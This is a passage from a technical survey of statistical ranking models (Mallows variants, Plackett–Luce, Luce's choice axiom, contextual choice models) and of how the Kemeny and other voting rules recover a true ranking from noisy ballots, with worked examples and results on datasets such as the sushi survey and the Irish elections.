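| Spearman | Squares of the places moved, added up | 12 | 18 |
| Hamming | Alternatives at a different rank | 4 | 2 |
| Cayley | Fewest exchanges of any two alternatives | 3 | 1 |
| Ulam | Fewest alternatives to take out and reinsert | 1 | 2 |

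Ulam distance suits a voter who shares the general view except about D. Hamming and Cayley distances make D A B C the more distant ranking, even though it keeps A, B and C in order. They therefore suit mistakes in matching items to slots better than differences in taste.

The normalising constant can be computed without summing over all m! rankings for the Cayley, Hamming and Ulam distances as well as the swap distance, although Sørensen and colleagues state that this is possible only for the swap distance. For Cayley distance the constant is (1 + φ)(1 + 2φ) ⋯ (1 + (m − 1)φ). For Hamming distance it is a sum of at most m + 1 terms, one for each possible number of displaced alternatives. For Ulam distance the sum has one term for each way of writing m as a sum of whole numbers, which gives 42 terms for ten alternatives and 204,226 for fifty. *PerMallows*, by Irurozki, Calvo and Lozano, provides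 software for sampling and fitting with all four distances.

The footrule and Spearman distances have no such formula for the normalizing constant. Sørensen and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. They draw rankings from a simpler distribution that resembles the target, divide each ranking's weight by its probability of being drawn, and average the results. The constant doesn't depend on the central order, so they can compute it in advance for a grid of spread values.

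A Markov chain then estimates the model by proposing small changes to the central order. Each proposal moves one alternative a few places and shifts those in between. The chain accepts or rejects each move according to how well the new order fits the votes.

Twelve people ranked 20 potatoes by weight, first by looking and then by holding them, in a test that compared distances where the true order was known. Each distance was scored by the expected number of potatoes that the fitted model put in the correct place. For the visual rankings, Spearman distance did best, closely followed by the footrule, and the swap distance did worst. When people held the potatoes, the footrule was slightly ahead of the swap distance and Spearman was far behind. Twelve judges are too few to settle which distance is best, but the results changed between the two tasks even though the potatoes were the same, which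 is a reason not to choose a distance by habit.

### Learning the distance from the votes

Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the distance along with the model's other parameters. For each alternative, they raise the number of places it moves from the central ranking to a power α, then add up the results. An α of 1 gives the footrule, 2 gives Spearman distance, and values close to 0 approach Hamming distance, because any move then adds about the same amount to the distance. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−β × distance), where β sets the spread.

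Their method has two steps:

1. Find the order with the smallest total footrule distance to the votes. This is a problem of matching alternatives to ranks, which standard algorithms solve quickly.
2. Holding that order fixed, choose α and β so that the model's average distance, and the average rate at which the distance changes with α, both equal their values in the votes.

The first step can use the footrule before α is known because the true central order minimises the expected distance for every positive exponent. Alimohammadi and Asgari prove that, if the model is correct, the estimates of all three parameters converge to their true values as the number of votes n grows, with errors in α and β that shrink like 1/√n. Their bound on the chance of finding the wrong central order can't hold in general because it doesn't depend on β. As β approaches zero, the votes become uniform and carry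 no information about the central order.

For α of at least 1, they also prove that an efficient sampler exists. The chance that an alternative lands far from its central place falls exponentially with distance, so the sampler skips moves beyond a limit that grows logarithmically with m. It then fills the ranks in turn, keeping track of which nearby ranks are still free. Efficient sampling for α below 1 remains an open problem.

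They tested the model on expert rankings of American college teams and on the sushi survey, each with ten alternatives. The last three columns show how often each model ordered a pair correctly on rankings that it had not seen:

| Dataset | Fitted α | Learned distance | Swap distance | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Football | 0.44 | 53.5% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Basketball | 1.10 | 59.9% | 56.4% | 49.5% |
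| Sushi | 0.76 | 51.6% | 51.1% | 48.2% |

At the football exponent, a move of nine places counts only 2.6 times as much as a move of one, against 11 times at the basketball exponent. Experts are therefore more likely to rank a football team far from its usual place than a basketball team. The gain over the swap distance is clear for basketball but small for football and sushi, and the sushi exponent varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The comparison with Plackett–Luce is hard to trust because its accuracy of 48.2% is worse than tossing a coin, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation for a model with nine free parameters fitted to 4,000 sushi rankings.

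Alimohammadi and Asgari report much larger gains with 100 teams, where the fitted exponents are close to zero, but these results are weaker evidence. Their calculation allowed no team to move more than seven places. Their theorem justifies this shortcut only for exponents of at least 1, so the tiny exponents may come from the shortcut. The reported scores also conflict, because the learned model's rank correlation of 0.56 for basketball implies that it ordered 78% of pairs correctly, while the reported accuracy is 96%.

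### More weight at the top

*On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) replaces the swap distance with the reverse major index, which depends only on pairs of neighbours in the voter's ranking. If the alternatives at ranks i and i + 1 reverse the central order, the index increases by m − i, where m is the number of alternatives. For the central order A B C D and the ranking D B A C, placing D directly above B adds 3, and placing B directly above A adds 2. The index is therefore 5, while the swap distance is 4. Exchanging the top two alternatives of the central order gives an index of 3 and exchanging the bottom two gives 1, while the swap distance is 1 in both cases.

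The main attraction is a simple formula for choices from a menu. If a voter sees k of the alternatives, the one that ranks i-th among them in the central order is the voter's favourite with probability

φ^(i−1) / S(k).

The ordinary Mallows model gives the same formula for the full list, but not for menus that leave gaps in the central order. For those menus, the best method that Feng and Tang cite needs a fast Fourier transform. Their model also has closed formulas for a voter's top two or more choices from a menu. This simplicity has since made the index attractive for training language models.

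Under this formula, the better alternative on a menu of two wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart the two are in the central order. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, the first beats the last on 67% of ballots, compared with 99% under the ordinary Mallows model. The formula can also give whole rankings odd probabilities. When the central order is A B C and φ = 0.5, B C A is twice as probable as B A C, even though it puts the best alternative last. Feng and Tang's index is not symmetric, so the distance from one ranking to another may differ from the distance in the other direction.

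They tested the model on the survey of ten kinds of sushi, using each respondent's ranking to work out what that person would choose from various menus. They fitted the models to the choices of 4,000 respondents, from either the full menu alone or three menus, and then predicted the other 1,000 respondents' choices from all pairs or all menus. The reverse major index compared favourably with both Mallows and Plackett–Luce across these settings, whether respondents were modelled as one group or several. Feng and Tang report a consistent result on e-commerce data.

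Feng and Tang's model outperformed the Mallows model on the sushi data, but the test shows only that their model is easier to learn from choices, not that it describes sushi preferences better. The Mallows model had to be fitted to the choices with a heuristic. Feng and Tang prove that this heuristic can fail to find the right parameters even with unlimited data, and its scores in the experiment varied widely.

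### Arranging the alternatives on a tree

All the generalised Mallows models so far use a single chain of alternatives, which makes it hard to express strong preferences within groups and weak ones between them. For example, voters may strongly prefer apples to bananas and cherries to durians, but hardly care how the two pairs compare. A chain that contains both strong preferences also forces a strong preference between a fruit from one pair and a fruit from the other.

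Meek and Meilă (2014), in *Recursive Inversion Models for Permutations*, use this example to motivate a model in which the alternatives are the leaves of a binary tree. At each branching point, the model merges the ranking of the left group with that of the right group, keeping the order within each. Every pair that the merge puts in the wrong order multiplies the probability by that branching point's own φ. (The literature abbreviates both recursive inversion and repeated insertion models as RIM.)

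In the fruit example, one branching point joins apple and banana with φ = 0.45, another joins cherry and durian with φ = 0.20, and the root joins the two pairs with φ = 1.11. The value above 1 means that voters slightly prefer the second pair, so the most probable ranking is cherry, durian, apple, banana. The ranking durian, apple, banana, cherry has two reversals at the root, because durian is above apple and banana, and one within the second pair, because durian is above cherry. Its weight is therefore 1.11² × 0.20, or about 0.25. Dividing by the normalising constant, 12.9, gives a probability of 1.9%.

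The constant is easy to compute because it is a product over the branching points. One that merges a alternatives with b others contributes

[S(1) × ⋯ × S(a + b)] / [S(1) × ⋯ × S(a) × S(1) × ⋯ × S(b)],

with its own φ in every S. A binary tree with m leaves has m − 1 branching points, so the model has as many φs as generalised Mallows. If all of them are equal, it becomes the ordinary Mallows model, and if each branching point splits off one alternative, it becomes generalised Mallows by alternative. The extra flexibility comes from the shape of the tree, which the votes must also determine.

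Meek and Meilă compared their tree model with generalised Mallows on the Meath ballots and the sushi survey, scoring both on rankings held back from the fitting. The tree model includes generalised Mallows as a special case, so it would almost automatically score higher on the training data. On the held-back rankings, across 50 random splits of each dataset, it had the higher likelihood in 98% of runs on Meath and in every run on sushi.

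The trees are also easy to read. In Meath, candidates of the same party usually form a branch, and a single candidate from an extreme party splits off near the root with φ close to 1, so that candidate can appear almost anywhere in a ranking. The sushi tree shows a strong preference order among the three kinds of tuna that matches their usual prices. Sea urchin splits off from everything else with a φ of 1, which spreads it evenly over the ten ranks. This captures only part of the pattern, because respondents are sharply divided about sea urchin.

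## How do Plackett–Luce and other choice-based models differ from Mallows?

A central order shows that one alternative is ahead of another, but not by how much. Choice-based models give each alternative a strength and derive the rankings from those strengths.

The idea comes from psychology. L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) concerns people who compare specimens, such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called a discriminal process, and this reaction varies from one occasion to the next. The observer prefers whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction on that occasion.

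To apply this to rankings, give alternative i the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ + noise,

where uᵢ is fixed. A voter draws a utility for every alternative and ranks them from highest to lowest. Alternatives with similar values of uᵢ often change places, and alternatives with very different values rarely do. In the simplest of Thurstone's versions, the noise terms are independent draws from one normal distribution. He chose the normal distribution provisionally. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes his suggestion that others might try triangular and other shapes. Normal noise also has a practical drawback, which is that the probability of a ranking is an integral over many dimensions with no short formula.

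### From Gumbel noise to Plackett–Luce

A short formula does exist for Gumbel noise, which falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The Gumbel distribution has one peak, like the normal, but a longer tail on the right.

To find the formula, define the weight of alternative i as wᵢ = e^(uᵢ) and look at Tᵢ = e^(−Uᵢ) in place of the utility. The chance that Tᵢ exceeds t is e^(−wᵢt), so Tᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate wᵢ. Higher utilities correspond to shorter waits, so the ranking is the order in which the events occur. Waiting times of this kind have two convenient properties:

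1. The event for alternative i occurs first with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.
2. The time already spent waiting has no effect on the time still to wait. After the first event, the others therefore compete as if they were starting afresh.

Each rank thus goes to one of the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to its weight. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For a ranking that lists a first, then b, and so on down to y and z, the formula is

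P(a b … y z) = w_a / (w_a + w_b + ⋯ + w_z) × w_b / (w_b + ⋯ + w_z) × ⋯ × w_y / (w_y + w_z).

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the model has m − 1 free parameters. If the weights add up to 1, each one is the probability that its alternative comes first.

The model is partly named after Robin Plackett, who described it in 1975 as a model of a horse race. Second place goes to whichever horse would win a race among the remaining horses. Marden also describes a version in which a person draws coloured balls at random from a vase and ranks the colours in order of first appearance.

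Take weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. A comes first with probability 4/7, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so A B C has probability 8/21. The table compares the model with the Mallows example from earlier, which had φ = 0.5 and the central order A B C:

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce calculation | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A B C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A C B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
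| B A C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B C A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C A B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C B A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With only two alternatives, the formula reduces to w_a/(w_a + w_b), the model Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. The same expression gives the probability that a ranks above b in a longer Plackett–Luce ranking, whatever the other alternatives are. In the example, A ranks above B with probability 2/3 and above C with probability 4/5.

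Babington Smith's procedure, in which a judge compares every pair and repeats all the comparisons until the results are consistent, gives a different model from Plackett–Luce when the judge uses Bradley–Terry probabilities. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A B C has a probability of 0.432, compared with 0.381 under Plackett–Luce, and A ranks above B on 70% of ballots, compared with 67%.

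### How special is Gumbel noise?

A voter with noisy utilities could draw a utility for each alternative once and sort them, or draw fresh utilities at every rank and pick the best remaining alternative. The two methods usually give different probabilities, but they agree with Gumbel noise. Marden is inclined to see this agreement as "a bit of a fluke". It follows from the second property of the waiting times, because fresh draws don't change the probabilities if earlier waiting has no effect.

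Yellott proved that, up to changes of scale and location, Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that makes choice probabilities proportional to fixed weights in every pair and every set of three. Pairs alone are not enough, since other distributions can reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. In economics, where the same formula is called the logit, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits Daniel McFadden with a similar result from 1974.

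Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from the requirement that offering k identical copies of every option should not change the probability of choosing each kind. It seems reasonable, for example, that someone choosing one drink from coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when offered k identical servings of each. Gumbel noise meets this requirement because taking the best of k draws adds ln k to every drink's utility and leaves the shape of the noise unchanged. With normal noise, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, so the favourite drink would be chosen more and more often.

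In practice, Plackett–Luce, which assumes Gumbel noise, differs little from a model with normal noise. Luce's 1959 book includes a table of paired comparisons in which the two models give almost identical predictions. Marden conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions give much the same choice probabilities and recommends using whichever is easiest to work with, which he guesses is the Gumbel. Convenience is therefore a stronger reason to prefer Plackett–Luce to a normal model than evidence about how people's tastes vary.

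### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning utilities or noise. His choice axiom concerns only the choices that people make from different menus. If S is part of a larger menu T, the chance of choosing an alternative r in S from the full menu T is

P(r from T) = P(something in S from T) × P(r from S).

Marden illustrates Luce's choice axiom with a choice among Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite. The chance of choosing Coke is the chance of choosing a cola times the chance of choosing Coke over Pepsi. The axiom implies that the ratio between two alternatives' chances is the same in every set of options that contains both. Luce has a separate rule for pairs in which one alternative always wins. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) characterises the Plackett–Luce model as the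 choice axiom combined with independent choices from the top down.

Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's axiom fails for near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour. *Debreu's choice model* explains that the new bus should leave the car's share at one half and cut the blue bus's share from one half to one quarter. But if the commuter is equally likely to choose either vehicle in every pair, the axiom requires equal weights and gives each vehicle a third.

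Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, use an example with a train and three buses of different colours. People choose each bus over the train 60% of the time when only those two are available. When all four are available, each bus gets 20% of the choices and the train gets 40%. Every bus is then more popular than the train on one menu and less popular on the other, which no fixed weights can reproduce. Weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train fit the pairs but would give the train only 2/11, or 18%, of the choices from the full menu.

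The problem comes from treating the noise as independent, as *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, explains for McFadden's version of the example. A commuter who is in the mood for the red bus is also in the mood for the blue one, so the two buses' utilities should rise and fall together. Replacing Gumbel noise with independent normal noise would not help, because three equally good alternatives would still get a third each. Thurstone's most general model allows correlated noise.

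The Mallows model can't represent the bus example either. With three alternatives, its first-choice probabilities are in the ratio 1 : φ : φ². The two buses are equally likely to be ranked first only if φ = 1, and then the car also has a probability of one third.

Gul and colleagues repair Luce's rule by applying it to attributes. In their example, the traveller first chooses between "bus", with weight 3, and "train", with weight 2, and then picks one of the vehicles with that attribute. This gives the intended 20% and 40%. They also prove that such models can approximate any choice probabilities generated by random utilities, including correlated ones. But attributes depend on the person, and a commuter who cares about colour would not regard the buses as duplicates.

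In rankings, near-duplicates tend to appear next to each other, as the APA ballots clearly show. A Plackett–Luce model that matches the candidates' shares of first places has weights proportional to their first-place counts. It predicts that Kiesler and Bevan, the two research psychologists, will fill the top two places on about 772 ballots, and the clinicians, Siegle and Wright, on 577. The actual numbers were 1,233 and 834.

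A single set of Plackett–Luce weights for the whole electorate clearly fails to reproduce this excess. But the figures don't show that any individual voter violated Luce's axiom, because the combined ballots could show the same excess if academics and clinicians each followed a Plackett–Luce model with their own weights.

### Mallows as a series of choices

A Mallows voter can also fill the ranks from the top. If k alternatives remain, the voter picks the one that is i-th among them in the central order with probability

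φ^(i−1) / S(k), with S(k) as before.

In the Mallows model, each better alternative that the voter skips multiplies the probability by φ. With φ = 0.5, the first choice among A, B and C has odds of 4 : 2 : 1, as in the Plackett–Luce example. This is why, for each letter, the rankings in the table that begin with it have the same total probability under both models.

The models differ once B has taken first place. A and C are now next to each other in what remains of the central order, so the Mallows odds of A over C fall from 4 : 1 to 2 : 1. The Plackett–Luce odds stay at 4 : 1 because the strengths of A and C have not changed. Mallows does not give each alternative a separate strength, so a choice depends on where the alternatives stand among those that remain.

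The Mallows model therefore violates Luce's axiom. Under this model, the probability that a voter prefers A to C also changes from 16/21 (about 0.76) over all ballots to 2/3 on ballots where B comes first. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability is 4/5 in both cases.

This matters when people rank only a shortlist. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) describes Plackett–Luce as context independent, so an analyst need not know whether people ranked only the shortlist or ranked every alternative before the others were removed. The analyst needs this information for Mallows, because A beats C with probability 2/3 if people ranked only the shortlist and 16/21 if they ranked everything.

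Weights can also describe gaps of different sizes between alternatives. With weights of 100, 99 and 1, the first two alternatives are almost tied, and each beats the third about 99% of the time. A Mallows model must give the same majority to both pairs of neighbours in the central order. Generalised Mallows by rank relaxes this, but its φ still depends on which rank the voter is filling, not on which alternatives are left. Plackett–Luce therefore suits two strong candidates and one weak one better. The plain Mallows model needs less information from the voters because its only parameters are an order and one number.

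### Comparing the families by their formal properties

In *Probability models on rankings* (1991), Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci compared families of models by a set of formal properties. The first three rows of this table concern their criteria, and the last adds a limit on how much agreement each model can express:

| Property | Mallows | Plackett–Luce | Independent normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
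| Voters can build rankings by independent choices from the top | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Reversed rankings belong to the same family | Yes | Only if all weights are equal | Yes |
| There is a single most probable ranking | Yes, if φ is below 1 | Yes, if the weights all differ | Yes, if the utilities all differ |
| One ranking can have all the probability | Yes, at φ = 0 | No | No |

**Stagewise choice.** The first property is called L-decomposability, after Luce. The choice at each rank may depend on which alternatives remain, but not on the order of those already placed. Csiszár (2009), in *On L-decomposability of random orderings*, gives an equivalent definition: given which alternatives fill the top k places, their order is independent of the order of the rest. For instance, if Kiesler and Bevan have taken the top two places, which of them came first does not affect how the other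 three are likely to be ordered.

With three alternatives, every distribution has this property, because the first choice determines which two remain. With four or more, the property restricts the distribution, though much less than Luce's axiom does. For ten alternatives, a model that assumes only this property has 4,097 free parameters, compared with 9 for Plackett–Luce and more than 3.6 million for the saturated model. Csiszár lists Plackett–Luce, Babington Smith's model and Mallows with swap distance among the models that have the property, and notes that Mallows-type models with Cayley or Ulam distance lack it.

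If rankings follow a Mallows model, their reversals also follow a Mallows model, with the central order reversed and the same φ. This is because reversing both a ranking and the central order leaves the swap distance between them unchanged.

Reversed Plackett–Luce rankings, by contrast, don't generally follow a Plackett–Luce model. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, A comes last with probability 11/105, B with probability 30/105 and C with probability 64/105. (*Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) uses the kind of alternating sum that gives A's probability as 1 − 2/3 − 4/5 + 4/7.) If the reversed rankings followed a Plackett–Luce model, its weights would have to be proportional to 11, 30 and 64. C would then rank below A on 64/75, or 85%, of ballots. But C ranks below A on 80% of ballots, so no set of weights fits the reversed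 rankings.

A ranking's probability can therefore depend on whether people rank from the top or the bottom. Suppose voters choose the worst alternative first and work upwards. To keep the paired comparisons the same, let the chances of A, B and C being chosen as worst be proportional to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The ranking A C B then has probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229, compared with 0.190 when voters start from the top.

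Luce, and later Block and Marschak, proved that choices can satisfy the axiom both from best to worst and from worst to best, and give each ranking the same probability either way, only if voters are indifferent between all the alternatives. Yellott (1980) traces the conflict to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*. Symmetric noise, such as normally distributed noise, always gives a reversible model. A few asymmetric distributions do too, but only up to a limited number of alternatives.

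The conflict is small. Yellott found by computer search that, with three alternatives, the direction of ranking never changes a ranking's probability by more than 0.05, a difference he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. But a large survey could detect it, since with 5,000 respondents ranking in each direction, the 0.038 difference in the example would be nearly five standard errors.

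Mallows and Plackett–Luce each have a single most probable ranking, which is the central order in Mallows and the order of the weights in Plackett–Luce. Both also have a stronger property called complete consensus. If two rankings differ only by swapping two alternatives, the ranking that puts the better one higher is more probable. Marden notes that the alternatives' chances of finishing in the top k places must therefore follow the same order for every k below the number of alternatives, with the best alternative the most likely.

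The APA ballots fail this test. Kiesler has more first places than Bevan, but Bevan appears in the top two on 2,572 ballots to Kiesler's 2,569, and in the top three on 3,885 to Kiesler's 3,362. Switching from Mallows to Plackett–Luce cannot solve this problem, because both models assume that the population agrees, apart from noise, on who is best.

Plackett–Luce can't represent complete agreement among voters, because finite positive weights give every ranking some probability. Severo, Karrer and Nolte (2025) mention this limitation in *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations*. Making the weights more unequal brings the model closer to full agreement, but slowly. If each of ten alternatives has ten times the weight of the next, the first has a billion times the weight of the last, but the most probable ranking still has a probability of only 39%.

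### Letting alternatives affect each other

Since stagewise choice allows far more than either model uses, one way to gain flexibility is to keep it and drop Luce's axiom. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander do this in *Learning Rich Rankings* (2020) with a model called contextual repeated selection. Voters still fill the ranks from the top, but the weight of an alternative x now depends on which others remain:

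weight of x = exp(sum of u_xz over every other remaining alternative z).

The number u_xz measures how the presence of z affects the appeal of x. Each ordered pair of alternatives has its own number, so ten alternatives need 90.

Both earlier families are special cases. If u_xz is ln φ whenever z is above x in the central order and 0 otherwise, each better alternative still available multiplies the weight of x by φ, as in the Mallows model. If u_xz is −ln w_z, the weight of x becomes w_x divided by the product of all the remaining weights. That product is the same for every x, so it cancels and leaves Plackett–Luce.

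The model can also solve the bus problem if each bus halves the other's weight and all other effects are zero. With all three options available, the car has weight 1 and each bus has weight 1/2, so the car's share is a half and each bus's share is a quarter. Any two of the three are still evenly matched.

Those values give sensible choices from a menu but not sensible rankings. Once one bus is ranked first, the other bus and the car are equally likely to come second, so the car ends up between the two buses on a quarter of ballots. If half the voters prefer buses, the other half prefer cars, and nobody cares about colour, the car should never come between the buses. Different values can describe this case closely by making the second bus beat the car almost every time after the first bus is chosen, while keeping the first-choice shares at a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. The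 numbers u_xz therefore describe successive choices in a ranking, and may be a poor guide to what the same people would choose from a shorter menu.

To reduce the number of parameters, Seshadri and colleagues give each alternative two lists of r numbers, one for how it affects other alternatives and one for how it responds to them. They compute u_xz by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. This requires far fewer parameters than the full table when there are many alternatives and r is small. For sushi at r = 8, however, the lists contain 160 numbers and the full table only 90.

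They compared the models on rankings held back from the fitting, using five different splits of each dataset. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per ranking, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Plackett–Luce | Contextual, r = 1 | Contextual, r = 8 | Mallows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.94 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Meath | 8.46 | 8.23 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| Dublin North | 8.36 | 8.18 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
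| Dublin West | 6.36 | 6.27 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 112.1 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |
| PrefLib, complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.54 | 7.05 |

The contextual model fits much better than Plackett–Luce in most of these cases. On the sushi data, the difference of 0.77 means that it gives a typical unseen ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett–Luce does. Impartial culture would score 15.10 on the same data, so the contextual model improves on it by nearly twice as much as Plackett–Luce does. The exception is the collection of complete rankings from PrefLib, where the extra parameters bring no benefit.

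The Mallows scores are weak evidence about the Mallows family. On sushi, setting φ = 1 would have scored 15.10 with any central order, far better than the reported 22.23. Seshadri and colleagues found the central order with a greedy approximation and then fitted the spread numerically, and they qualify the poor result with "at least fit this way". A failure in that procedure is a much more likely explanation than a defect of the model, so the comparison with Plackett–Luce is more reliable than the one with Mallows.

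In the Irish elections, the contextual model predicts first choices about as well as Plackett–Luce, but predicts the next few places much better. It also predicts the third choice better than the fourth, even though voters have fewer candidates left to choose from at the fourth. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Once a voter has ranked one or two candidates from a party, a good model should raise the chances of that party's remaining candidates, which fixed weights cannot do.

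The added flexibility may require many more ballots. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the full model's estimates is at most proportional to m⁷/n, compared with m/n for Plackett–Luce. They believe the m⁷/n bound is too high, and in simulations the error grew only in proportion to m²/n. Even at that rate, doubling the number of alternatives would require about four times as many ballots to keep the total error the same, whereas Plackett–Luce would need twice as many.

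## When does a voting rule recover the true ranking?

The models so far describe how votes are distributed. If every ballot is a noisy report of one correct ranking, the same models can help find that ranking. A method of estimating it from the ballots is then a voting rule.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet treated voters as judging a question that has a right answer, with each voter right more often than wrong. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with two alternatives, in which 100 people who are each right 60% of the time split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if the minority is, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58. When some voters are better judges than others, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight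 of someone who is right 60% of the time.

For three or more alternatives, Condorcet assumed that voters judge each pair separately with the same error rate, which is the idea behind the Mallows model. He solved the case of three alternatives but made mistakes with four or more. Two centuries later, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) derived the general solution from the same argument.

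### From Mallows votes to the Kemeny rule

Suppose n voters independently draw their rankings r₁, …, rₙ from a Mallows model with an unknown central order c. The probability of the whole profile is the product of the n Mallows probabilities:

P(profile) = φ^(d(r₁, c) + ⋯ + d(rₙ, c)) / Zⁿ.

Z is the same for every central order, and φ is below 1, so the profile is most probable when the exponent is smallest. The most likely central order is therefore the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the votes. John Kemeny proposed this ranking in 1959 as a kind of average of the votes, and the rule that returns it is called the Kemeny rule. The rule doesn't require knowing φ, because φ affects how much more likely the best ranking is than the others, but not which ranking is best.

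The total distance from a ranking to the votes depends only on the head-to-head vote counts. If the majorities form a ranking, the Kemeny rule returns that ranking, because any other ranking would contradict at least one majority. If they form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking has to contradict at least one of them.

Young (1994) works through Condorcet's own example, in which 33 of 60 voters prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. One profile with these results has 23 ballots for A B C, 17 for B C A, 10 for C A B, 8 for C B A and 2 for B A C. The total distances are:

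| Ranking | Total swap distance |
|---|---:|
| B C A | 76 |
| A B C | 80 |
| B A C | 86 |
| C A B | 94 |
| C B A | 100 |
| A C B | 104 |

The Kemeny ranking, B C A, disagrees with 18 voters on B and C, 25 on C and A, and 33 on A and B. It breaks the cycle by reversing the narrowest majority, A over B, as the rule always does with three alternatives. With φ = 0.5, B C A is 16 times as likely to be the true order as A B C, but with φ = 0.9 it is only 1.5 times as likely.

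Other rules produce different rankings from the same ballots. Plurality gives A B C, the most common ballot. So does the single transferable vote (STV), the elimination method introduced earlier as the Hare system. Borda's rule gives B A C.

### The most likely winner

The alternative at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Young (1988) showed that Condorcet was wrong to assume otherwise, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative.

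Condorcet used an example of this against Borda. Among 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, Jack, with a total distance of 73. Borda's rule puts Paul first because he beats Jack by a wider margin than Peter does.

If every ranking is equally likely to be the true one before we see the votes, the probability that Peter is best is proportional to φ⁷³ + φ¹³⁰, with one term for each ranking that puts him first. For Paul it is φ⁷⁴ + φ¹¹³. Peter is more likely to be best when φ is below about 0.94, and Paul is more likely above that. But these votes seem much less noisy than a φ of 0.94 would imply. Their average distance from the Kemeny ranking is 0.90, which is what a Mallows model with φ = 0.5 predicts, and at that φ Peter is twice as likely as Paul to be best. Condorcet's answer is therefore the better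 one in this case, although his general claim is false.

In *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Elkind and Shah cite proofs that, for a given profile, the alternative most likely to be best comes first in some Kemeny ranking when φ is close enough to 0 and is a Borda winner when φ is close enough to 1.

### How hard is it to find the Kemeny ranking?

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in m unless P = NP. A computer can check all 720 rankings of six alternatives, but this quickly becomes impractical as m grows.

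Exact methods do much better by settling some pairs before searching. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, Phung and Hamel (2025) consider a ranking that puts y above x even though most voters prefer x to y. The ranking can be changed by moving x to just above y or y to just below x. Either move increases agreement with voters on this pair, but may reduce it on pairs involving the alternatives in between. If a weighted average of the two moves' effects on total agreement is positive whatever lies in between, at least one move must improve the ranking, so every Kemeny ranking has x above y. Each settled pair limits which alternatives can lie between other pairs, so repeating the test can settle more pairs.

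In one example with eight alternatives and four votes, eight rankings tie for the smallest total distance, and they agree on 24 of the 28 pairs. The new test finds all 24, while an earlier version finds 13. Combined with integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, the method solves cases with up to a thousand alternatives. The problem is NP-hard, however, so the method may fail on much smaller profiles if few pairs can be settled early.

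Liu and Moitra (2021) note in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* that when votes actually come from a Mallows model, efficient algorithms find the most likely ranking with high probability.

### Which rules are the most likely answer under some noise model?

The Kemeny rule gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking if the noise follows the Mallows model, so other rules may be maximum likelihood estimators under other kinds of noise. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) asked which common rules have such a noise model, assuming voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution.

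Every scoring rule, which gives points for each rank and adds them up, is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. In the model for estimating the winner, each voter puts the truly best alternative in rank r with probability proportional to 2^(points for rank r) and orders the rest at random. Multiplying these probabilities over the voters adds the points in the exponent, so the alternative with the most points is the most likely winner. Conitzer and Sandholm give a similar construction for estimating a whole ranking.

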